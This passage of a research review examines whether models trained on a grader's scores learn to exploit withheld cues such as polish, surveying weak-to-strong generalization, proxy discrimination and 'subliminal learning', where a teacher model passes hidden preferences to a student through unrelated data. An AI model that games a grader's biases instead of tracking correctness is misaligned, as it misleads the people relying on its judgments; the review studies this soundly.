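
The annotator experiment comes close to this test because it used BERT both for the task and for recognising annotators. Using the student's own base model matters because a weaker model may miss clues that the student would detect, as the comparison of text encoders showed.

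For a cue with a numerical value, such as polish, the test also gives a figure for leakage. Among items with the same true answer, calculate

share explained = 1 − (average squared error of the prediction / variance of the cue)

No predictor can have a smaller squared error than E[C | X], the average value of the cue among items that look the same. Leakage is therefore at least as large as the share of the cue's variance that the copy explains, apart from chance variation in the test sample. If the cue has a variance of 1 and the copy's squared error is 0.7, leakage is at least 0.3. If the squared error is 1, the lower bound is 0, which holds for any input.

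**When the test finds nothing**

A failed prediction therefore sets no upper limit on leakage. The research on authors contains several cases where one method failed and another succeeded on the same texts:

- **Different models.** DeepSeek V4.1 Flash named 5.4% of the conference reviewers, while Claude Fable 5.2 named 55%.
- **Different ways of comparing texts.** In the test with news articles, Zhang and Zhang got an F1 of 0.500 by comparing embeddings, however many samples they used. Their own method reached 0.827.
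- **Different amounts of reasoning.** Fable 5.2 identified 8% of comments from Reddit accounts it knew slightly when it reasoned briefly, and 38% when it reasoned for as long as possible. This group contained only about 19 accounts.

Lermen and colleagues tried to match 987 LinkedIn profiles to accounts in a pool of about 89,000 Hacker News accounts. At the same 90% precision, an older method that used listed attributes such as employer and city found 0.1% of the matches, while language models found about 55%. Someone who ran only the older method might have concluded that the accounts were safely anonymous.

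A developer can make a negative result more convincing by training on more examples until accuracy stops rising, and by checking that the same set-up can find a cue known to be present. The result for sampling settings is fairly persuasive because the classifier that failed to recover them had succeeded in recovering sources.

**When the test finds the cue**

A successful prediction shows that the cue is available, but not that the student uses it. Tschantz drew this distinction for proxies. The test trains the copy to predict the cue, whereas the student may learn other patterns first.

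Even a clue that a model mentions may make no difference to its answer. When Desai and colleagues asked models whether a person or an AI had written a text, Claude Opus 5.5 sometimes argued that a text must be human because it contained a date from before modern chatbots. The team then changed every year in 190 dated documents to 2026. At most four of the model's verdicts on who wrote the prose changed, no more than when the team reran the same prompt.

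### Cues that these studies did not measure

None of these studies tested whether an answer's polish can be predicted from its plain text. The closest evidence is that an answer's source can still be inferred after its formatting is removed, but the source is only a partial clue to polish. The studies also did not test whether a shortened answer reveals its original length, or whether a graded item reveals who graded it or whether the grader was tired or in a hurry.

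Whether a student can recover some of these cues depends more on the project's design than on the text. Suppose a grader tends to prefer whichever answer comes first. If the project randomises the order, the answers contain no information about it, but if the project always shows the newer model's answer first, a student that can identify that answer can also infer the order.

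## Does a student that can recover a cue use it?

A student that can recover a cue may not use it. It uses the cue if, among equally good answers, its predictions rise and fall with the traces of the cue that remain in its input.

*Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible* (2021) examined language models after training meant to reduce their reliance on two superficial clues, word overlap between two sentences and the presence of a negation. The training made the clues easier to extract from the models' internal features. A developer who checked only whether a classifier could extract the clues would have concluded that the training had backfired, regardless of whether the models used them.

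There is also direct evidence that students copy errors. In many of the main experiments by Burns and colleagues, students agreed with their supervisor noticeably more often than the supervisor was right, which is possible only if the students repeated some of its mistakes.

### What makes a student rely on a proxy

A student may rely on a cue partly because it is easy to extract. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) distinguish a feature's predictivity, which is how reliably it indicates the training labels, from its availability, which is how easily a network can extract it. They generated data with two features and made one more available by multiplying its signal. When the weaker signal indicated the right class 90% of the time and the other only 85%, but the other was 64 times as strong, networks relied on the stronger signal more than the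 best possible classifier would. Linear models showed little of this bias, and deeper networks showed more than shallow ones.

The team found the same bias with pictures of a circle and a square whose colours indicated the class. An image model relied too heavily on the larger shape, even when the smaller shape's colour predicted the class more reliably. Stylistic habits are probably available in a similar way, because they recur throughout an answer, while the step that makes an argument wrong may take up one line.

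Pretraining also affects availability. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (2023) cites a finding by Lovering and colleagues that a feature's influence on a model can be predicted from how easily the model can extract the feature after pretraining and how much evidence the fine-tuning data provide. The paper finds a similar bias towards more extractable features when models learn from rewards.

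A student can learn the difference between following a cue and following the truth only from pairs where the two disagree. Suppose the more polished answer is also the correct one in 95 of 100 pairs. If the grader is always right, a student that picks by polish has an easy rule and disagrees with only five labels. A student that picks by correctness would disagree with the labels on the same five pairs if the grader always picked the polished answer.

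With 40 conflicting pairs instead of five, the wrong rule produces 40 disagreements. Frequent conflict therefore helps a student whose grader is accurate and harms one whose grader is biased.

**How much the student trains.** In the score formula, a student that uses its best guess at polish lowers its average squared error by

b² × leakage × Var(C | Y)

The table continues the example of a proxy whose correlation with polish is 0.9. The answers are equally good, and the noise has a standard deviation of 1. The last column gives the number of scores needed for the proxy's weight to typically be twice its standard error, a common threshold for telling an effect from chance.

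| Points the grader adds per unit of polish (b) | Unfair gap between answers 2 units apart | Reduction in squared error | Scores needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.90 | 16% | About 20 |
| 0.1 | 0.18 | 0.8% | About 500 |
| 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.03% | About 12,000 |

When the grader's preference is a fifth as strong, the unfair gap is also a fifth as large, but the student needs about 25 times as many scores to learn the preference. A student that must find the proxy among thousands of other features would need even more. Withholding the cue may therefore seem to work in a small trial but fail when the developer trains on the full dataset.

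A student can learn a proxy before it learns the truth. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) tracked a model trained on Waterbirds, a set of bird photographs in which the background usually matches the type of bird. The model learned one shortcut faster than the correct labels and another more slowly. Stopping training early would have kept out only the slower shortcut.

Burns and colleagues found that when the student was much larger than its supervisor, its accuracy often rose at first, then began to fall before the end of the first pass through the training data. On language tasks, stopping at the best moment would have raised the PGR by about 15 percentage points, but finding that moment requires correct labels. Stopping when agreement with the supervisor's labels peaked gave only about a third of that benefit. Standard ways of restraining a model during training, such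 as stronger weight decay (a penalty on large weights), did not significantly improve results.

### Equal error rates, different errors

In 2023, Burns and colleagues tested how much the pattern of a supervisor's errors matters. For each of several language tasks, they started with correct labels and flipped some of them until the error rate matched that of a real weak model. They chose which labels to flip in five ways:

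- at random
- on the longest prompts
- on the shortest prompts
- where a strong model trained on correct labels was least confident
- where that strong model was most confidently correct

Although every set of labels was equally accurate, the students' results varied widely. With a real weak model's labels, students often improved at first and then learned the errors. They learned errors on the longest prompts much faster. With random errors, they often kept improving throughout training.

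Length is easy to detect, and in this test it determined exactly which labels were wrong. The result shows that students use a cue that is both easy to detect and informative, but it doesn't show which property matters more.

Li and Cai show that a grader's accuracy alone does not determine the student's, and they prove how much the student's error can vary. If the student learns the function closest to the grader's that it can represent, its error can lie anywhere between the minimum set by its limits and that minimum plus the grader's error. A developer who chooses graders by accuracy alone may therefore reject the most useful one, if its errors are large but mostly ones the student cannot represent.

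*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) tested whether the similarity between supervisor and student, measured before training, predicts the student's gain. It used 12 pairs of open models and 15 of the tasks that Burns and colleagues used. Li and Cai cite it as evidence that gains depend on the supervisor's accuracy and also on how well the two models complement each other.

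### A grader's verdict in the prompt

Burns and colleagues also developed a training method that makes students copy fewer errors. Their auxiliary confidence loss trains the student on a mixture of the supervisor's label and the student's own current verdict:

target = (1 − α) × supervisor's label + α × student's verdict

The student's verdict is its current prediction rounded to 0 or 1. The weight α starts at 0 and rises over the first fifth of training to 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the others.

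**Example: disagreeing with the supervisor**

Suppose an answer is correct, but the supervisor is certain that it is wrong and labels it 0. A student gives it an 80% chance of being correct, which rounds to 1. With α at 0.75, the target is 0.25 × 0 + 0.75 × 1 = 0.75. Training moves the student's estimate from 80% towards 75%, so its verdict stays correct. Ordinary training would push the estimate towards 0.

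If the student already gave the answer a 30% chance, its verdict would round to 0, and so would the target. The method therefore strengthens whatever the student believes when α starts to rise, so it works only if the student has not learned the error by then.

With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the confidence loss raised the median PGR on language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. Students agreed with their supervisor less often, mainly because they repeated fewer of its mistakes. The method had little effect or did some harm when supervisor and student were close in size. The method also sets the cut-off for rounding so that half of each batch counts as correct, which suits only tasks with a few possible answers in known proportions.

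The team also tried the confidence loss in the experiment described earlier, with the supervisor's verdict in every prompt.

| Average PGR | Original tasks | Verdict in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | About 0.2 | 0.002 |
| Confidence loss | About 0.8 | 0.046 |

This is the limiting case of a perfect proxy, where PGR is exactly 0 in the earlier yes/no example. The confidence loss still helped on several tasks, but its average gain was small compared with the margin of error (0.108). This is probably because students learned to repeat the verdict before α had risen far, and the confidence loss then reinforced the copying.

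A verdict in the prompt is also about as available as a proxy can be, since it appears in the same words every time. The experiment does not show what a student would do with an equally informative proxy scattered across many small features of the text.

### Unusual backgrounds

Liu and colleagues also calculated how much a student gains when backgrounds can mislead it, as in the earlier example of cows and camels. In their setup, the supervisor learns from labelled examples, a minority of which have an unusual background. It then labels new examples for the student, and the proportion with unusual backgrounds may be different in this new set.

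The result is simplest when the two models represent backgrounds in entirely different ways and the student has unlimited examples. Let k be one more than the number of background features the supervisor uses, and let s measure how sharply usual and unusual backgrounds differ. Up to the same constant,

supervisor's error = k + s × (test share − supervisor's share)²

student's error = 1 + s × (student's share − supervisor's share)²

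The larger the squared difference between the minority's share of the student's data and its share of the supervisor's data, the smaller the student's gain.

**Example: when the student does worse**

Suppose k is 3, and unusual backgrounds make up 40% of the supervisor's data, 10% of the student's and 50% of the test. The supervisor's error is 3 + 0.01s and the student's is 1 + 0.09s, so the student is worse whenever s exceeds 25. If unusual backgrounds also made up 40% of the student's data, its error would be 1, which is always lower than the supervisor's.

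In this case the student cannot copy each background-dependent error, because it does not represent backgrounds as the supervisor does. It instead learns the supervisor's average behaviour over the student's own examples, and that average is most accurate when those examples have the same mix of backgrounds as the supervisor's. Withholding a cue could have the same side effect. If a model grader learned mostly from plain answers and then scored mostly polished ones, the student would learn the grader's average error on polished answers, even with no leakage. This applies to errors caused by limited training data, not to a fixed preference for polish, which the grader would show whatever the mix of answers.

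Liu and colleagues tested the theory on four sets of images. They used five pretrained vision models as supervisors and students, and trained only the final layer of each.

| Dataset | What the models classify | Misleading feature | Minority share in the original data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Type of bird | Background | 5% |
| BFFHQ | Age | Gender | 0.5% |
| BG-COCO | Cats and dogs | Indoor or outdoor scene | 5% |
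| ImageNet-9 | Objects | Background | 0% |

The effect of balancing the students' data depended on what data the supervisor had learned from. As the students' data became more balanced, they gained more if the supervisor's data had been balanced and less if it had been unbalanced.

The team also proposed a remedy that does not require knowing which examples belong to the minority. After the usual training, the developer trains the student again on only the examples where it is most confident, using a loss that penalises it less for confidently disagreeing with the supervisor. If the student gives the supervisor's label a probability of 1%, the ordinary loss is 4.6, while the new loss can be as low as 0.99. Average accuracy improved in 67 of 70 comparisons. The mean relative improvement ranged from 4.3% on BFFHQ to 11.7% on ImageNet-9.

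The improvement does not show that students stopped using the background. When the supervisor's data were unbalanced and the student's were balanced, selecting confident examples removed more of the minority from the student's data, which made its mix closer to the supervisor's. The method may also be less useful for language models. Burns and colleagues had tried the same type of loss and found no improvement, although they did not also select examples by the student's confidence.

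### Inferring a fact that no example states

No single label reveals a grader's habit, but a student might infer it from thousands of labels and then apply it to answers unlike any in its training data.

*Connecting the Dots* (2024) tested whether language models can make inferences of this kind. In one task, the researchers trained GPT-3.5 on statements of the distance or direction between known cities and a place named only by a code, such as "City 50337". All the known cities were at least 2,000 km away, and the distances contained random error. The trained model then identified the city 56% of the time, without seeing the training statements again. It could also answer questions about the city's country and typical food.

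Another task is closer to learning a grader's tendencies. Each model trained on individual flips of a coin that landed heads either 70% or 80% of the time. Telling these coins apart with 90% confidence takes at least 122 flips. From the models' answers about the coin's bias, the researchers could tell which coin a model had seen for 22 of 24 GPT-3.5 models and all eight GPT-4 models.

These results show that training can combine many weak observations into one general fact that a model can state and use, but not that a student would infer a grader's habits when the cue is missing. Each city and coin had its own name, which appeared in every relevant example, whereas nothing in a plain-text answer marks it as one that had bullet points. When the researchers removed such names in a task with arithmetic functions, models did better than chance but still poorly. There was also no competing explanation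 for the observations, but a student that learns from a grader can explain most labels by the quality of the answers and needs the grader's habits only to explain the rest.

A student can also copy a grader's habit without being able to describe it, as the score formula shows. Inferring the habit as a general fact would matter mainly for new cases. For example, a student that had inferred that its grader favors polish could reward forms of polish it had never seen the grader score.

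Imran, Lamb and Atkinson (2025), in *Out-of-Context Abduction*, tested whether models can recognise a source they have only read about. They trained GPT-4o on descriptions of three fictional chatbots and then showed it sample replies. It could name the chatbot that always answers in German, but it struggled with the other two. Seeing examples from the chatbot that uses words beginning with vowels made GPT-4o less likely to give the correct name.

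In a second experiment, the researchers trained models on replies in which more and more words began with vowels. A model that had already read the description picked up the habit more strongly than one that had not. By analogy, a student that has read about how people grade might learn a particular grader's habits from fewer labels. Both studies used older models, so those models' failures are weak evidence about what current models can infer.

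### Acting on dialect

Language models act on some proxies without training on a particular grader's labels. *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (2024) gave language models texts in African American English and standard American English, without mentioning the writers' race. The models matched speakers of African American English with less prestigious jobs. In a hypothetical murder case, they chose the death penalty significantly more often when the defendant's statement was in that dialect.

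Using larger models did not solve the problem. Training on human feedback widened the gap between what models expressed openly about race and how they treated dialect. A developer who checked only for open statements about race might have thought the training had worked.

The study shows that models use dialect as a proxy, but not that they first infer the writer's race. They may have learned to associate the dialect itself with certain jobs. The result for a job applicant is the same either way. Likewise, if a student had learned to associate an answer's style with high scores, the result for that answer would be the same whether or not the student first inferred the withheld cue.

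*Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026) used tweets that express the same intent in the two dialects. Models showed more bias when they compared two tweets than when they rated each one separately. This could matter for students that read two answers together before choosing one. The reward models that Burns and colleagues trained score each answer separately, which avoids this effect.

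### Traits that pass through unrelated data

The routes described so far depend on some feature of the input that predicts the cue. Cloud and colleagues described a different one, subliminal learning, in 2025. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, explain the procedure:

1. Tell a "teacher" model that it loves cats, and have it continue lists of random numbers.
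2. Delete every continuation that contains anything other than numbers.
3. Train a student on the rest, without telling it about cats.
4. Ask the student for its favourite animal.

The student sometimes answers "cat", although a reader would find nothing about cats in the teacher's numbers. The original explanation depends on the two models starting from the same parameters. Learning to reproduce the teacher's output then moves the student's parameters towards the teacher's, so the student also acquires the teacher's preference. Removing a cue from the student's input would not prevent this, because the student acquires the preference from the output it learns to imitate.

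Later tests gave mixed results on how robust the effect is. Nief and colleagues found it with LoRA, which trains a small addition to a model instead of all its parameters, but not when they trained the whole model. It also depended on the system prompt, the standing instruction that precedes a conversation. A model that mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers before training did so in 50.4% afterward, but in only 12.9% when the researchers left out the system prompt used in training.

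Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, did find the effect when they trained all the parameters of Pythia-160M, a much smaller model. They also found a far weaker effect between models with different starting parameters. When teacher and student were the same Pythia model, 97% of students ended up with a stronger preference than any student in a comparison group, typically by 35 percentage points. When the models differed in both their starting parameters and the order of their training data, the figures were 19% and 0.8 points.

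Some of the signal may be an ordinary statistical pattern. Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's numbers with random ones that had the same overall frequencies. In the Pythia models, the random numbers still passed on 40% to 92% of the preference, compared with 5% to 36% in another model family.

A human grader shares no parameters with a student, so this route matters mainly when a model does the grading, and most when grader and student are versions of the same model. In a set-up close to that case, from *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026), a model told to love owls scores pairs of answers from existing preference datasets. A student then trains on selected pairs, starting as the same model without that instruction. The paper's main finding is that regularization, which restrains how a model fits its training data, makes subliminal learning stronger. Developers often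 use regularization to keep a student from fitting errors in its labels, but when the grader is closely related to the student, regularization could also help pass on the grader's preferences.

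## Do stronger students copy more of their grader's errors?

A stronger student could copy more of its grader's errors, or fewer. It can find fainter traces of a withheld cue, which helps it predict where the grader went wrong. But it can also recognise correct answers more easily, so a bonus for polish is less likely to mislead it. In the main experiment on this question, stronger students copied fewer of these errors, but the errors in that experiment were probably hard to predict.

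### Why copying might increase

Prince and Schwarcz (2020) argue in *Proxy Discrimination in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Big Data* that models will get better at substituting proxies for forbidden traits as AI improves and datasets grow. A model can use any variable that correlates with its target, even if nobody can explain the correlation. If a regulator bans the obvious proxies, the model will use less obvious ones.

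Their argument applies to traits they call "directly predictive", which carry information about the outcome that no other available data capture more directly. For a health insurer, a gene that causes a disease is such a trait. Other traits predict an outcome only because they correlate with something measurable, such as a college degree. A model with data on the degree no longer has to use the trait, so more data and better AI can reduce discrimination in these cases.

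Polish directly predicts the grader's scores, because the score formula adds points for it whatever the answer's quality. If polished answers scored higher only because they were better, a stronger student could judge quality from the text and ignore the polish. Prince and Schwarcz make a legal argument and do not measure how fast proxies improve, but newer text encoders did identify an answer's source more accurately than older ones.

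Abram Demski, who wrote the 2025 essay about the textbook full of typos, reaches a similar conclusion from learning theory. We can think of a student as holding many hypotheses about how the labels arise. If one of them matches the grader exactly, the student will settle on it given enough labels, because no other hypothesis predicts them as well. A strong enough student with unlimited labels should therefore imitate its grader.

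Demski also explains why this might take a very strong student. Suppose a grader thinks a coin either always lands heads or always lands tails, and gives each view a 50% chance. Labels drawn from this grader one at a time look like flips of a fair coin. A student could have both of the grader's hypotheses and many more, yet none that describes a fair coin. Demski compares modelling the grader to emulating an old games console, which takes a much more powerful computer than the console. But human students often learn to give the answer a teacher wants without being far cleverer than the teacher.

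Demski proposes limiting the total influence of the grader's labels, so that each new label counts for less than the one before. Giving every label the same reduced weight would only delay the imitation. Demski admits the formal details are unfinished.

Demski's argument implies that strong students will eventually use all the information that leaks about a withheld cue, but it does not establish how much leaks.

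### What happened when credit models improved

Mortgage data offer a partial test of the claim that better models rely more on proxies. In *Predictably Unequal?*, Fuster, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues (2022) compared traditional and machine-learning models that predict default. Their summary of an earlier draft, on the economics website VoxEU, covers about 10 million US mortgages made between 2009 and 2013. None of the models compared there used race. When they replaced a traditional logit model with a more flexible random forest, predicted risk fell for about 65% of white and Asian borrowers but only about 50% of Black and Hispanic borrowers.

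The new model could have produced this difference by triangulation, which means combining permitted variables to work out a borrower's race. Or its flexibility could have let it find complex patterns in income, credit scores and loan size that predict default regardless of race. Fuster and colleagues separated the two explanations in two steps:

1. Add race to the logit model. The gain in accuracy shows how much this model could benefit from knowing race.
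2. Keep race in the model and switch to the random forest. The model gains nothing by working out race, because it already has it, so the researchers attribute the further gain to flexibility.

The first step produced less than 10% of the total gain on each of three accuracy measures. Reversing the order of the steps changed the figures but not the conclusion. The published paper also attributes the changes mainly to flexibility.

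A small share of the accuracy gain can still matter for the gap between groups. If accuracy is measured by squared error, a step that brings a tenth of the improvement typically changes predictions by a third as much as the step that brings the rest. Changes due to race also differ systematically by racial group, while many of the others cancel out within each group. In the online loan study, too, adding race and gender barely changed overall accuracy but corrected errors for whole groups.

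The result also depends on how useful race was for predicting default. It added little here, so even a model that triangulated race perfectly had little to gain. A student has more to gain from guessing polish when its grader gives a large bonus for it. Flexibility is also less desirable when the labels come from a fallible grader, because a flexible student can learn complicated patterns in the grader's errors as well as in the truth.

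### Larger students that copied less

In 2023, Burns and colleagues found that larger students consistently agreed less with their supervisor's errors than smaller students. They called this surprising because they had trained every student to imitate its supervisor, without early stopping, and the larger students had more capacity to do so. The trend was the same on a measure that accounts for the student's confidence.

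The language tasks had yes/no answers, so a student agrees with its supervisor's error whenever it gets the same question wrong. A larger student makes fewer mistakes of every kind, so it would share fewer of the supervisor's errors even if it were just as prone to copying them as a smaller one.

**Example: three students with the same supervisor**

Suppose the supervisor answers 70 of 100 questions correctly. The table compares a small student with two possible larger ones.

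| Student | Wrong where the supervisor was wrong | Wrong where the supervisor was right | Accuracy | Agreement with the supervisor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 15 of 30 (50%) | 14 of 70 (20%) | 71% | 71% |
| Larger, evenly better | 12 of 30 (40%) | 7 of 70 (10%) | 81% | 75% |
| Larger, better mainly where the supervisor was wrong | 6 of 30 (20%) | 7 of 70 (10%) | 87% | 69% |

The small student and the evenly better one are both 30 percentage points more likely to be wrong when the supervisor is wrong than when it is right. The evenly better student shares fewer of the supervisor's errors than the small one does, but it agrees with the supervisor more often overall because the supervisor is usually right. For the last student, the difference is only 10 points, and overall agreement falls.

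Larger students also agreed less with their supervisor overall in the experiments by Burns and colleagues, so their improvement was not even across questions. They may have copied the supervisor less, or they may have improved most on hard questions, which the supervisor was also likely to get wrong. Comparing each student with the same model trained on correct labels would help separate these explanations.

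Burns and colleagues suggest that pretrained models have trouble fitting the errors of smaller ones, at least when there is limited data for fine-tuning. Greater disagreement can be a good sign. According to *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* (2025), earlier theory gives the bound

student's error ≤ supervisor's error − (disagreement − ε)

A student that disagrees more with its supervisor is therefore guaranteed a larger improvement, as long as the remainder ε stays small.

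PGR was less consistent, rising with student size on language tasks but falling on chess puzzles. PGR can fall without more copying, because the ceiling also rises with student size. For example, if the supervisor scores 40%, a student that reaches 55% with a ceiling of 70% has a PGR of 0.5, while a larger student that reaches 58% with a ceiling of 85% has a PGR of 0.4. On chess, the team got better results from a chain of students, each larger than the model that labelled its data.

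**Why human graders may be easier to copy**

Burns and colleagues warn that these results may make imitation look easier to avoid than it will be, a problem they call "imitation saliency". A large student may never have learned features that help predict a small model's mistakes, but a future model will probably have a clear internal representation of human behaviour, which would make a human grader easier to imitate. Demski similarly expects more imitation if the student's pretraining data contain a lot of the weak model's output.

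Pretraining data contains many human judgements, such as product reviews, exam marking and arguments about which answer is better. Any student trained on such text could start with a good idea of what people tend to overrate, and a larger student's idea is likely to be more accurate.

### Newer models and shared errors

Goel, Strüber and colleagues, in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, developed a measure of how much two models' errors overlap. For yes/no questions, when only the final answers count, it is

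similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often two models with the same accuracies would agree if their errors were independent. Two models that are each 90% accurate would agree on 82% of questions by chance, so if they agree on 91%, their similarity is 0.5. In the example with three students, similarity to the supervisor is 0.30 for the small student, 0.34 for the evenly better student and 0.12 for the other. The full measure also uses the probabilities the models give each answer, and counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement.

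The team paired four supervisors of 1 to 3 billion parameters with three students of 7 to 9 billion, and trained the students with the confidence loss. Students gained more when they were less similar to their supervisor before training (the correlation between similarity and gain was −0.85). Much of this correlation reflects differences in accuracy. It weakened to −0.35 after the team controlled for the accuracy gap between supervisor and student, but remained statistically significant.

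Goel and colleagues also compared each student with the same strong model trained on correct labels. On questions that this model got right and the supervisor got wrong, the student was right 71.9% of the time, so it gave the supervisor's wrong answer about 28% of the time. The 28% figure is a better estimate of copying than agreement on all errors, because it leaves out questions that were too hard for the strong model. It may still include some errors that the student would have made anyway, since two training runs of one model rarely give identical answers. The students were all of similar size, so the experiment does not show whether copying changes with strength.

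The students also learned from the supervisor. On questions that the supervisor got right and the strong model got wrong, the students were right 42.2% of the time. *Incentivizing Strong Reasoning from Weak Supervision* (2025) found that a less accurate teacher can be more useful. Its student, a 7-billion-parameter maths model trained on worked solutions, did better in most cases with a 1.5-billion-parameter teacher that reasons at length than with a 32-billion-parameter teacher that does not, even though the smaller teacher scored 27.5% on one set of competition problems and the larger one 42.5%. These results are about written reasoning, so they are only weak evidence about errors copied from labels or scores.

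**Errors that need no copying**

In a separate analysis of 130 language models, Goel and colleagues found that more capable models make more similar mistakes. They compared each model only with models of similar accuracy from other developers. Question difficulty did not seem to explain the trend, since similarity was only slightly higher on harder questions.

This matters when the grader is also a model, because the student may already share some of its errors. Withholding a cue cannot remove an error that the student would make without any labels. The team also had nine models judge answers from 39 others. Every judge gave higher scores to models whose errors resembled its own, even after the team controlled for accuracy. A judge may therefore approve a wrong answer that the student would also accept. These results do not show whether human graders' errors overlap more with those of stronger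 students.

### Student strength, number of labels and quality of proxies

Li and Cai's theory shows how both predictions can be right. A student that can represent more functions misses less of the truth, but it may also inherit more of the supervisor's error. Making a student stronger can therefore help at first and then do harm.

**Example: when greater strength starts to hurt**

In the earlier score example, the correct answer is better by 0.6, but the wrong one has 2 more units of polish, for which the grader adds a full point. On average, the student passes on a share of this point equal to the leakage it can use. In the table, the correct answer's advantage and the usable leakage depend on the student's strength. The numbers are made up.

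| Student | Advantage it can detect | Leakage it can use | Correct answer's lead | Lead if the text leaks at most 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Medium | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Strong | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Very strong | 0.6 | 0.8 | −0.2 | 0.3 |

The very strong student picks the wrong answer if the text is full of proxies, but greater strength helps or does no harm if the text leaks little. A developer who tests only weak and medium students would see an improvement in both columns and could not tell which case applies.

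**More labels**

Demski assumes unlimited labels, while Burns and colleagues fine-tuned their students on limited data. This difference alone could explain why the copying Demski predicts did not appear. Theoretical work treats the number of labels and the student's size as separate factors. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* finds that both matter when the student is larger than its teacher. *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (2026) cites a finding by Oh and colleagues that stopping a student's training early improves its performance when data are abundant. This suggests that a student trained for a long time on plenty of labels can learn its teacher's errors.

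The type of error matters too. *Improved Scaling Laws via Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Ridge Regression* (2026) studies when a student's error can fall faster than its teacher's as the amount of data grows. If the teacher's error comes mostly from variance, the effect of chance in its training data, this is always possible as long as the teacher is not already optimally tuned. If the error comes mostly from bias, such as a steady preference for polish, it is possible only in some settings.

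A stronger student may also need fewer labels to learn a given error. Liu and colleagues suggest that a strong model can represent the typical background for a cow or camel simply if it learned during pretraining where those animals usually live, while a weaker model needs a more complicated representation. In their theory, the simpler representation helps because the student picks up less of the noise in the teacher's labels. But if the grader has a steady preference based on some cue, a student that already represents that cue simply could learn the preference from fewer examples.

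**Better proxies**

Burns and colleagues' tests with prompt length and with the supervisor's verdict in the prompt suggest that copying also depends on how good the proxy is. Larger students copied less when the errors were a small model's natural ones, for which the text may have held only weak proxies. That finding may not apply to a cue that leaves clear traces throughout an answer.

### An experiment to separate the explanations

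Researchers could test these explanations by hiding a known cue and controlling how much the text reveals about it. They could start with pairs of answers to maths or coding problems, one correct and one wrong, so the right answer is easy to check. In a random 20% of pairs, the wrong answer would get extra formatting and the grader would prefer it. The students would see both answers as plain text. Because these pairs are chosen at random, they would be no harder than the others, which would remove a problem with the 2023 results.

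The researchers would then vary four things separately:

- **Accuracy of the proxy.** They would add a feature to the text that indicates whether the formatting misled the grader, with an accuracy from 50%, which is no better than guessing, up to 100%.
- **Form of the proxy.** In some runs this would be a single phrase that any student can detect. In others it would be many small habits of wording, each only weakly informative.
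- **Strength of the student.** They would use several sizes of one model family, with the same pretraining data.
- **Number of labels.** For example, they could use 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000.

With five levels of accuracy, two forms, four sizes and three amounts of data, this would take 120 training runs before any repeats. Goel and colleagues did 180 runs with models of up to 9 billion parameters.

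Spreading the proxy over many habits matters because a single phrase gives a stronger student little advantage. Suppose each habit is right 60% of the time, independently of the others. The table shows what the best possible student would do in 100 pairs, depending on how many habits it could combine. This student has unlimited labels and can always recognise the correct answer.

| Habits the student can combine | Grader's errors copied, out of 20 | New errors, out of 80 |
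|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 11 | 6 | 2 |
| 25 | 12 | 3 |
| 101 | 19 | 1 |

If real students behave like this, larger ones will copy more when the proxy is spread out, but size will matter much less when it is a single phrase. If copying falls with size even when proxies are spread out and labels are plentiful, that would be strong evidence for the more optimistic view.

Larger students will also be better at finding the correct answer. To separate this from their skill with proxies, the researchers could give larger students harder problems, chosen so that every student would reach the same accuracy if trained on correct labels. They would then measure how much more often each student is wrong on pairs the grader mislabelled than on other pairs. They should also record the student's confidence, because leakage can distort confidence without changing any verdicts.

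Comparing two artificial graders could also test the warning about imitation saliency. One would overrate something people often overrate, such as confident wording, and the other would overrate something arbitrary, such as sentences with an even number of words. The two preferences would be equally strong, and their proxies equally accurate and equally easy to detect. If students learned the human-like preference from fewer labels, and the difference grew with student size, experiments with small models as supervisors would probably underestimate how much strong students copy from people.

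## Can the proxies be removed as well?

A developer who finds that the student can reconstruct a withheld cue could also remove the proxies. Researchers have tried this inside the model, in the recorded features of each case, and in the text.

### Training against an adversary

A neural network turns a text into a list of numbers, called a representation, and computes its prediction from those numbers. If the representation contained no information about polish, the prediction could not depend on polish. Adversarial training is meant to remove that information. It adds a second classifier, the adversary, which is trained to predict polish from the representation, while the network is trained to produce representations that make the adversary fail. Once the adversary does no better than guessing, the information appears to be gone.

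In *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, Elazar and Goldberg (2018) tested whether adversarial training really removes an attribute. They trained a network to judge the sentiment of tweets while hiding the writer's race, which the dataset's creators had estimated from wording and location, from an adversary trained to predict it. Guessing would be right 50% of the time, and the adversary was right 49% of the time. They then trained a new classifier, with the same design as the adversary, on the finished representations. It was right 56% of the time, and 59.7% of the time on tweets not used in the adversarial training. In three other combinations of task and attribute, the new classifier was right between 57.3% and 63.1% of the time.

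A network in training only has to defeat its current adversary, so Elazar and Goldberg tried larger adversaries, heavier penalties and several adversaries at once. Five adversaries reduced the recovery of race to 54.8%, but with ten the network could no longer learn its main task. Some of the remaining information seemed to lie in rare words, which may not appear often enough in training to lose their association with one group.

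Incomplete removal can still be useful. If a cue is split evenly between two values and a classifier predicts it with accuracy a, leakage is at least (2a − 1)². By this formula, the adversary reduced the lower bound on leakage from 0.084 to 0.014, far below the level that changed the outcome in the earlier examples, though the actual leakage may be higher.

### Equal averages

Linear erasure edits a trained network's representations without retraining the network. *Null It Out* (2020) describes iterative nullspace projection (INLP), which trains a linear classifier to predict the attribute, deletes the direction the classifier used, and repeats. One round is rarely enough, because other directions often carry part of the same information.

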